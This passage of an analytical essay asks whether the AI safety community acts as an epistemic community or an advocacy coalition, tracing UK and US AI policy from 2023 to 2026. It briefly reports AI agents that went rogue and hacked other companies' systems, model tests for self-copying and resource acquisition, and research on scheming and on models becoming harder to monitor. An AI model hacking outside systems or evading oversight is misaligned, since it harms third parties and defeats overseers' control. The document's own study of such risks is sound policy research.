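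The community's own members have made similar criticisms. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, which effective altruists wrote after FTX collapsed, cites research on collective intelligence suggesting that groups reason better when they are diverse and egalitarian and draw on many sources of information. It describes effective altruism as "relatively homogenous, hierarchical, and insular". The essay also points out that people who aim to predict threats to all of humanity failed to notice that their own major donor was about to collapse. However, FTX also deceived professional investors, who had more reason to look.

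Defenders reply that ordinary academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Working with people one already knows is easier, and for about a decade the community had few outsiders to talk to, when most academics thought its concerns absurd. These reasons explain why the community came to work this way, but they are weaker reasons to continue now that safety has become a popular subject in universities.

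Another defence appeals to the members' track record, as in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *the ai people have been right a lot*. Members did expect rapid progress in AI when most people did not, but being right about this supports only the first link of the causal chain.

Insularity doesn't disqualify a group under Haas's definition. He expects members' credentials and tests of validity to keep others out and limit their say in the policy debate. He cites the sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter, who argued that the trust experts place in one another gives outsiders faith in specialised knowledge. If so, a closed circle should make a community more persuasive. The barrier around AI safety works less well for this purpose because it rests on reputation among members, which an official cannot check as easily as a doctorate or a publication in a respected journal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety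 and Alignment Research* proposes compulsory disclosure partly for this reason. The paper argues that a tight community would be less of a danger if outsiders could inspect the evidence and challenge its claims.

It is harder to say whether insularity has produced groupthink. One group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals, with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language saw it too readily. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the scheming papers. But the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' experiment disagreed more than people who thought alike about everything would have. The evidence fits a narrower charge, that members rarely question the size of the danger but argue freely about the rest.

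### Money from a few sources

The same few donors pay for much of the field. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Donors with ties to effective altruism also support much of the training for new researchers, including the MATS programme, where applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. Personal ties add to the concern, as the founder of one leading safety organisation, who later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

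Funders can affect a field without telling anyone what to conclude. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models, to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, students who wanted to work on interpretability got places and others did not, so researchers did not have to change their views to please anyone. But Hendrycks thinks the emphasis on interpretability is misguided, and his own organisation has a different research agenda. Nor has the popularity proved permanent, since Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

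There are two good replies to the charge. The first is that government research agencies had little interest in alignment work, so for years only private donors were willing to fund it. The second is that recipients don't always agree with their funders. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, published a long criticism of Coefficient Giving's influence. A single article is weak evidence, though, and a donor might tolerate criticism from a news site more readily than from a research group whose results contradicted the donor's strategy.

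Funding makes it harder to show that AI safety is an epistemic community in Haas's sense. He writes that when people in different countries collaborate on a common policy agenda without a shared material interest, this strongly suggests an epistemic community. In AI safety they often do have such an interest, because the same donor pays both sides of the collaboration. The grants do not prove that members' beliefs are insincere, but they make collaboration useless as a sign of belief. Similarly, a Mediterranean laboratory director could praise the pollution plan because it bought him instruments. Governments now also pay for some safety research, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. If researchers who moved from private to public money kept the same views, that would be better evidence that the views were their own.

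### Researchers inside AI companies

Company employment is the more serious problem, because an AI company gains or loses directly from what its safety researchers publish. One former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Transformer names neither source, and both describe only OpenAI, but any company that sells AI models has the same incentive.

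The usual reply is that researchers need the models. Only the developers can freely study their most advanced systems, and many researchers feel that work on less advanced ones is irrelevant. Krueger partly doubts this, because some company employees report having little more access than academics. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects this would be harder now.

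Haas predicts that shared beliefs will outweigh career pressure, but the former employees' accounts partly contradict this. Staff seem to have kept their beliefs and still avoided projects they did not expect the reviewers to approve. If so, officials receive selected evidence even when every researcher is honest. Haas classified Kapstein's bank regulators as only "epistemic-like" partly because they owed a duty to the governments they worked for. Company safety teams owe a similar duty to their employers, so it would be consistent to give them the same label.

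Belfield suggests another way to understand people in this position, as workers with bargaining power. He draws on research into trade unions, which distinguishes employees who "voice" their objections from those who leave. AI researchers can make their voices heard because companies cannot easily replace them. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew it. The employees needed only to make the contract more trouble than it was worth, even if they did not convince Google's managers that military AI was dangerous.

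A company may adopt a safety policy because its researchers persuaded it, which is the mechanism Haas describes, or because it fears losing them. That fear gives safety staff influence over their employer, but it may not give them influence over governments. For governments, the more pressing worry is that companies will use safety arguments to obtain rules that suit them.

### Advocacy coalitions

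The political scientist Paul Sabatier's concept of an advocacy coalition might fit the whole AI safety community better. In his definition, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* reproduces, members come from a variety of positions, including elected officials, agency staff, interest group leaders and researchers. They share basic values, causal assumptions and perceptions of the problem, and they coordinate their activity to a significant degree over time.

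Members of an advocacy coalition, unlike those of an epistemic community, need not be recognised experts. Funders, campaigners and sympathetic officials can all belong, and Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) also include consultants and journalists. But coalition members must coordinate, whereas Haas's experts need not meet regularly or even act together. The AI safety community coordinates well through its common funders, fellowships and forums. The evidence that it is insular therefore supports calling it a coalition, even though it weakens the community's claim to recognised expertise.

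The framework also allows coalition members to disagree about secondary beliefs and still work together. Weible and Nohrstedt distinguish these from two broader kinds: deep core beliefs, which are general values, and policy core beliefs, which concern one area of policy. In AI safety, the importance of future generations would be a deep core belief, and the claim that governments should restrain the developers of the most advanced systems would be a policy core belief. A view on the size of model at which testing should begin would be secondary.

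SB 1047 had a mixed group of supporters. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists the academics Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, along with the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic, Elon Musk, and Hollywood actors and unions. Meta, Google and several prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Because the supporters included Musk and the unions, they cannot be described as an expert network. They were not an advocacy coalition by Sabatier's definition either, since people can agree on one bill without sharing causal assumptions or continuing to cooperate. Weible and Ingold, in *What are advocacy coalitions and why do they matter?*, describe a coalition more loosely as an alliance around a shared policy goal, but they too expect its members to have similar ideologies. The Center for AI Safety and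 the academics who signed its statement are plausible members of a lasting coalition, while the unions look more like temporary allies.

AI safety may also contain more than one coalition. Some members think careful companies should build powerful AI before careless ones do, and many of these people work for AI companies. PauseAI's supporters think nobody should build it yet. If the two sides disagree only about timing, they belong to one coalition, but if they disagree about the policy core, they belong to rival coalitions that agree on the problem. The dispute looks closer to the policy core, because it determines whether an AI company is an ally or an opponent.

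On balance, "advocacy coalition" is the better name for the AI safety community as a whole, because it includes funders, advocates and officials who have no technical expertise. A group of researchers within it, mostly at universities and nonprofits, comes close to being an epistemic community, although its standards of evidence are still loose. Company safety staff are "epistemic-like", and the protest groups are a social movement whose organisers share the experts' causal beliefs.

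The advocacy coalition framework is broader and treats scientists and lobbyists as the same kind of participant, so a researcher who uses it can show that a coalition won without learning whether its experts made any difference. To learn that, the researcher would still need to separate the experts from their allies and find out which of them officials listened to.

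## Testing influence on one decision: the UK's AI Safety Institute

Britain's AI policy in 2023 is a good case for identifying which experts officials listened to, because the policy changed within months and the government published much of its reasoning. In March, ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators. By November, they had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute, the world's first state body for testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Members of the AI safety community worked on both projects, but their involvement alone does not show that they caused either.

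### Haas's procedure

Haas called the techniques for showing an epistemic community's influence "straightforward but painstaking". Researchers identify the community's members, for example by looking for names that recur on delegation lists or for people who write background reports and brief diplomats. They establish the members' beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographies and interviews. They trace what the members did and show how it affected decision makers at several points in time. They then ask which other credible outcomes the community's influence ruled out, and whether something else could explain what the decision makers did. Haas suggested that counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened otherwise, might help. He also advised studying policy before, during and after the time the community was active, to see whether its influence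 lasted.

Haas expected beliefs to be easiest to trace in fields that rely on equations, where the community's members would be the people whose models share the same key variables. AI safety researchers seldom argue with equations, so the evidence here has to come from what people wrote, said and worked on.

### Who the experts were

Several people the government later consulted already had the necessary standing. Yoshua Bengio, best known for helping to make capable AI systems possible, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Paul Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, and David Krueger led a research group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge. Unlike Bengio, Christiano and Krueger had built their careers on the belief that a capable AI system might not do what its developers intend.

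The heads of the AI companies are harder to classify. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all publicly compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war, but their companies sell AI. If they counted as members, any success the companies had would count as the experts' success. It is safer to treat them as company representatives who share some of the experts' beliefs.

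Those beliefs had reached Downing Street before 2023. In The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023), James Phillips, an outsider who worked at No 10 under Boris Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings, recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers. He said those at technology companies thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than the public discussion suggested, and some were frightened because they did not know how to control it. This is rare first-hand evidence of experts passing a causal belief to officials, but Phillips published it in the week before the summit, when he had good reason to remember the conversations that now looked prescient.

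The conversations also had little visible effect on policy at the time, even though officials had heard the argument from people who built the systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how Johnson's government adopted a "pro-innovation" approach in 2021 and, the next year, asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns instead of hypothetical ones. The 2021 strategy did end with a section proposing future work on catastrophic risks. The paper comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group close to the people whose influence is in question, so the group had no obvious motive to play down an early success.

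### The white paper of March 2023

The government set out its position on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five general principles to AI in their own fields, and ministers did not intend to pass a new law at first. They wanted to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself, and they called specific action on large language models "premature".

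Even so, the white paper did address extreme risks. The government proposed a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covered, and its examples included "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". It promised to work with researchers on alignment, and it considered tracking the computing power that companies use to train models, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size. It also mentioned a Foundation Model Taskforce, already announced, to build British capability in the models behind chatbots and help the country benefit from them.

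Officials therefore knew about existential risk before the events of that spring, but they treated it as one unlikely possibility to monitor. The question is why it became a priority. Within eight months the government had spent money, hired staff and gathered other governments because of a danger it had previously mentioned in an explanatory box.

### From the taskforce to the institute

The table classifies each step by whether the government adopted an idea, appointed a person or created a body. Its last column rates the evidence that the AI safety community was responsible, which can be weak even when the event itself is undisputed.

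| 2023 | Event | Kind of evidence | Strength as evidence of the community's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The government announces a taskforce to build UK capability | Body created | Very weak |
| April | A frontier AI researcher joins the technology department | Person appointed | Moderate |
| May | Sunak and three company heads discuss existential threats | Idea adopted | Moderate |
| June | The companies promise the government access to their models | Idea adopted | Moderate |
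| June to September | The taskforce hires researchers and names its advisers | People appointed | Strong |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park | Idea adopted | Moderate for the agenda, weak for national policies |
| 2 November | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Body created | Strong for its work, weaker for its existence |

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. In a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". By then, the taskforce was supposed to advance approaches to AI safety in addition to its original job of helping AI improve public services.

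TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) has the fullest account of the meeting. According to two people with knowledge of it, the conversation began politely with economic opportunities, and then Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The joint statement confirms that existential risk came up, but not who raised it or who had persuaded Sunak to care. Hassabis had briefed him on the subject that year, so the idea may have reached him through a company.

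In June Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks, and announced that the three companies would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The speech shows that he found expert warnings useful in public. It is weaker evidence of what had convinced him in private, which a historian would look for in his briefing papers.

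The appointments are much better documented. When the investor Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June, its parent department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most capable models). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. In its first progress report, Hogarth's team, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), credited him with materially influencing much of the government's work on AI safety. The praise came from colleagues, but a lone specialist in a large department would have had little competition when ministers asked technical questions.

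Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, his team had more than 50 years of combined experience with frontier AI, up from three. Some of the new staff had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at three organisations in the AI safety community: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Bengio and Christiano joined the advisory board, and Krueger helped plan the research. The board's other members were three senior national security officials, a doctor and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping organise the summit.

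The campaign group The Citizens saw these appointments as cronyism. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) traced more than $2.3 million in grants to Krueger from funders that the group linked to effective altruism, and pointed out that Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. These links are evidence that the two men belonged to the same network, but they do not show that the money got them their posts, since the government was looking for people with a rare kind of experience and the network had many of them.

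Most of the new arrivals came after May, so their influence cannot explain Sunak's interest that month, but it can explain what the taskforce did with that interest. One phrase may show how their thinking spread. The September progress report warned that without a neutral third party to test models, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same image in October, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), and a senior official repeated it to MPs in November as the prime minister's phrase. It is a common British idiom, so its reuse proves little by itself, but Haas's method involves tracing links of this kind.

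### The Bletchley summit

Clifford explained the reasons for the summit to MPs a week after it ended, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He told them that companies would soon release models that cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, the most advanced model behind ChatGPT, and that neither the government nor the developers could say in advance what those models would be able to do. He defined safety partly as whether a system's actions match its user's intentions, which is close to how researchers describe alignment. Haas and Haas would call this learning, since he gave a causal account that had not guided policy in March. However, he was defending a decision already made, and people in that position tend to offer their best reasons.

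Clifford counted four main results from the summit. All 28 countries that attended, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They agreed to commission a scientific report, which became the International AI Safety Report. Nine companies promised to let governments test their next models before release. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Clifford told MPs that in the summer the organisers would have been satisfied with putting AI safety on the international agenda.

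The declaration followed some of the community's reasoning. A draft that Fortune (2023) described in October gave the developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But the delegates did not endorse the community's worst fears about existing models, which they viewed as "relatively easily controlled" and no existential risk, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The declaration also committed its signatories to little. Clifford acknowledged that it created no formal obligations, and that the companies could in theory walk away from their own agreement the next day.

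On the second day, the UK government announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth staying on as chair and the advisers remaining with him. Emran Mian, the official in charge of digital technology, told MPs that the institute had £100 million until the end of the following financial year and a promise of similar funding for the rest of the decade. This is the clearest example in the case of what Haas meant by institutionalization, because people from the community now had posts, a budget and a testing programme that did not depend on another summit.

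### What the government gave up

The best evidence of a foreclosed outcome is the taskforce's original purpose. BusinessCloud listed its three aims as safety research, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's capabilities. Safety research came first, and the taskforce was to build up its work on the other two in later months. In September ministers told the UK Parliament that they had renamed it to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. With the same £100 million, it could have spent that summer on hospital software or a British language model. But the government postponed the other two aims rather than abandoning them.

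It also passed over researchers on bias and discrimination, who had as much to say about ChatGPT as safety researchers did. Most of the civil society groups in London that week were not invited to Bletchley and met separately at the British Library. Mian thought that critics had "massively oversold" the division. Several civil society groups did attend the summit, and the institute's staff showed delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the user was working class. These were real concessions, but the summit still concentrated on frontier models.

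Many in the community wanted binding rules for frontier developers and did not get them, but such rules were never likely, so nobody foreclosed them. In his October speech, Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He turned to experts when he was uncertain, as Haas would expect, but he also used uncertainty as his reason not to regulate. MPs on the committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, and Mian told them he had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. In Dunlop's scheme, this is closer to non-formal than to formal learning, because the experts supplied the knowledge and the government kept control of the goal.

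### Other explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Ritchie and colleagues believe it galvanised concern that the light-touch approach might not be enough. But when officials published the white paper about four months after the release, they still thought it too early to act. The shock may have taken time to have an effect, since governments draft white papers over many months and public alarm grew in the spring. ChatGPT probably explains why a prime minister wanted advice on AI in 2023, when his predecessors had not acted on similar warnings, but not which advice he took. It could have led him to worry about jobs, fraud or false information instead, and the European Union, which faced the same chatbot, chose to regulate developers.

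Sunak's wish for an international role is a stronger rival explanation, at least for the summit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had already suggested that Britain convene a global summit on AI in London, and after Brexit the government was looking for areas where it could lead. Sunak told an audience in October that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, Computer Weekly reported. But the Lords had proposed a summit on the ethical use of AI and had dismissed fears of superintelligent machines as "out of kilter with reality". Sunak could have sought an international role through a summit closer to their proposal.

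Diplomacy might also explain the change of subject. British officials defended the summit's narrow scope by pointing out that the G7, the OECD and other forums already dealt mainly with other aspects of AI. On this view, Sunak chose frontier safety because no other forum had claimed it. The community would still have mattered, since it had spent years developing the subject, but he would have valued its work as much for being available as for being right. Nothing in the public record rules out this explanation, and it fits Clifford's modest hopes for the summit.

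Company lobbying explains the terms of the policy better than its direction. The Citizens argued that big technology companies liked to talk about distant catastrophes because it drew attention away from the harm they were already doing. The companies did have access, as the prime minister had met three of their heads before his taskforce had a chair. The policy also placed few demands on them. The government asked for the weights of their models, the learned numbers that make up a model, because these would allow deeper testing. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. The two sides agreed instead that the government would test models on the companies' computers and the companies would keep no logs of the tests.

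If TIME's sources are right, though, the companies did not start the conversation about risk. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation also had little to gain from a new testing body, because the March 2023 white paper had already promised no new legislation. More likely, they accepted government testing because it was voluntary, much as DuPont found it cheap to give up CFCs once it had substitutes to sell.

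### Britain without the community

A useful counterfactual changes as little as possible. In this one, Sunak's government would have faced the same chatbots, company heads and diplomatic openings, but nobody outside the companies would have spent the previous decade studying catastrophic risk from AI.

The taskforce would almost certainly still have existed, because the government announced it before the turn to safety. It would probably have worked first on public services and British capability. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy group founded by the former prime minister, published a plan of that kind in June 2023. It proposed that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister and that the government move large sums into science and technology and plan to build ten times as much computing capacity. Hogarth did report jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so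 support for a powerful taskforce extended well beyond the AI safety community.

Sunak would quite possibly have hosted an AI summit too. Its subject would have been less predictable, and "safety" might have meant fraud, bias or cyberattacks. The national security agencies would have wanted to know whether chatbots could help terrorists build weapons, and they could have investigated this in secret with their own staff.

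Without the AI safety community, the part of the decision least likely to have happened is the creation of a public institute that tests models for signs that they could escape human control. In 2023 the department had only one researcher who knew frontier AI well. To assess the most extreme risks, it turned to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and acquire what they needed to keep running. Without such groups, the government would have had to borrow staff and methods from the companies it wanted to check. One can therefore be fairly confident that the community determined what the institute tested for and who did the testing, but one can do little better than guess whether Britain would have founded some kind of testing body by 2025 anyway.

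Haas's method would normally compare countries to settle whether a community had influenced a decision. Other governments had set up about ten equivalents of the British institute by late 2024, but many of them were following Britain's example and so can't show what governments would have done on their own. The community's own records don't settle the question either. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, welcomed the white paper and noted that concern about risks to society as a whole had grown since March. The submission documents an attempt at influence, but the government had already begun to move in that direction.

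### After the founding government

The change of government in July 2024 was the first test of whether the institute would last, and Labour kept it. After a year, the institute said it had more than 30 technical researchers, and its leaders included the AI safety specialists Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung. By the end of 2024, its staff were working with other governments and companies on thresholds for dangerous abilities, including abilities relevant to human oversight. They had tested 16 models, but often did not publish the results or say whether the developers had acted on them.

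Ministers had meanwhile become more interested in AI's benefits. According to the New Statesman, the cabinet agreed its commitment to AI in November 2024, when the new ministers were struggling with spending reviews and budget cuts. Before the election, Labour had promised to regulate the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in July 2025 that it had not yet done so.

In 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The most critical account is *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa. She notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes, harm to individual welfare and public accountability. A former technology secretary had questioned whether its staff should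 study bias or free expression. She concludes that the institute now deals only with security, by which she means protecting AI systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people.

Her list of deletions is good evidence that the remit narrowed, but most of the subjects she lists were priorities of AI ethics researchers. Catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, fits easily under the word "security". Loss of control is the better test of whether the founders' beliefs survived, because a model that evades its developers is not an outside threat, so a strict reading of the new name would exclude it.

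In 2026 the institute's researchers investigated why a model had behaved harmfully in one of their own tests and studied how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. They were still working from the founding causal belief that developers may not be able to predict or control what they build.

The founders' values are harder to find in the current institute. Its first mission, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* overview, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A mission framed around security puts more weight on the country and less on humanity. Individual researchers may still have joined out of concern for everyone, but the government can keep paying them without sharing that concern.

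Governments also have practical reasons to keep such a body. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who advises governments from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argues that being able to monitor AI also helps a government spot commercial opportunities and defend itself against foreign threats. She recommends using this overlap to keep safety work going when ministers lose interest. If she is right, the institute could have survived the renaming even if no minister believed in loss of control. The 2026 research on monitoring is stronger evidence of influence than the institute's survival, since it is less obviously useful to British companies or for defence against foreign attackers.

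## Access to government in the United States and China

Britain's institute survived a change of government, but the new ministers did not oppose testing AI models. The change of government in the United States in January 2025 was a harder test, because the new president opposed his predecessor's AI policy. In China the same leadership stayed in power, yet a small group of scientists and policy figures won a public role for their concerns about catastrophic risk. The two cases allow the comparisons between countries and between periods that Haas recommended.

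### How American experts gained and lost access

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI developers to promise to test the safety and security of their systems before release, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. In October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government before releasing new models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The order applied mainly to government itself, according to the AGORA policy database's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In November, at the Bletchley summit, the United States announced its own AI safety institute.

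Members of the AI safety community were well placed by then. Fellows paid by Open Philanthropy worked in congressional offices and federal agencies, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the British taskforce, went on to lead safety work at the American institute. But their posts do not show which policies they argued for or whether they had any influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. One of them, a former congressional staffer, thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The remark was about industry-funded staff, but a philanthropically funded fellow who understands the technology might also persuade a legislator not to support a bill.

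President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new one that, according to Platformer, effectively ended the testing requirements. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how these changes affected the American institute, whose founding director resigned. The government had promised $11 million to an international network of similar institutes, but $3.8 million of that was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration had largely dismantled.

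In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" but keeping many of the institute's core functions. A month later the White House published a plan for winning what it called the "AI race", according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

The order and the institute fared differently because one president can undo another's order with a signature, while an agency has staff, skills and agreements with companies that a new government may find useful. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some of the most advanced models before their release (Fortune, 2026). The testing programme's survival supports Haas's view that experts' influence lasts longer once it is part of an organisation. It also fits Whittlestone's argument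 that governments have their own security and commercial reasons to monitor AI, so it does not show that the new officials shared the founders' fears.

The events of January 2025 are less helpful for separating the influence of experts from the influence of their ideas. Within a short time, a new president with different goals took office, the executive order was revoked and the institute lost its director, so nobody can say how much of the policy would have survived if the same experts had kept their posts under the new president.

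### The return of official interest in 2026

In spring 2026 the Trump administration began to consider safety measures of the kind it had abolished. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government regarded it as a national security risk. Anthropic had given a preview to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120.

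The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were fighting over it in court. Even so, in April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Around the end of that month, the White House's cyber office discussed the security concerns in one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

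Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that future models might go through a process like the Food and Drug Administration's for drugs. Wiles and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, played the idea down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Bessent complained privately that a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

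Trump signed a scaled-back order on 2 June. It instructs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Levi and colleagues point out that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens with Trump attributing American leadership in AI partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

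OpenAI and Anthropic then reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. They also promised to try to prevent their tools from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. Basu noted that the one-page text mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

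In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Neither post is scientific. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and its purpose includes preventing too much regulation.

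The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt a basic company standard that the controls must meet |
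| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Biden's order had instructed companies to give the government their test results before a release. Official interest has returned, but the 2026 policies do not restore this duty to report. Companies may choose to give the government access, and their auditors and boards do much of the checking.

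### Whether experts or events brought the change

The timing suggests that events renewed officials' interest. It returned after Mythos, although most of the AI safety community had been making the same arguments for years and the community had fewer allies in the administration in 2026 than in 2024. The accord followed the hacking incidents. The comparison is even closer inside OpenAI, where, according to a New York Times report that Basu summarizes, executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is only indirect evidence about governments, because it concerns how a company listened to its own staff.

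Domestic politics gave the White House another reason to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. With congressional elections due on 3 November, a president could have wanted to be seen demanding safety even without an opinion about how AI systems acquire their goals.

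Events explain the form of the response less well. A government could treat AI hacking as ordinary computer crime, and the June order does this in part by telling the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The September accord instead treats the model's own behaviour as something to control. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the companies would adopt internal controls that "monitor the alignment of models". Alignment is the AI safety community's term for the problem, and the White House used it a few months after officials had been attacking effective altruism.

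The term could have reached the White House through the companies, which employ many safety researchers and helped negotiate the accord. Its use is also weak evidence of learning in Haas and Haas's sense. An official can ask a company to monitor alignment without believing that advanced systems tend to acquire goals of their own, because a model that breaks into a bank is a problem whatever the cause.

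Something like the June order would probably have been signed even if the AI safety community had never existed. The order deals with cyberattacks, and the NSA would have cared about a model that was good at them whether or not anyone had written about superintelligence. The order also has the NSA's director decide which models it covers, rather than CAISI, the agency that inherited the community's work. The accord's language about alignment is less likely to have appeared without the community, because someone first had to develop the idea that a model might do harm its designers did not intend.

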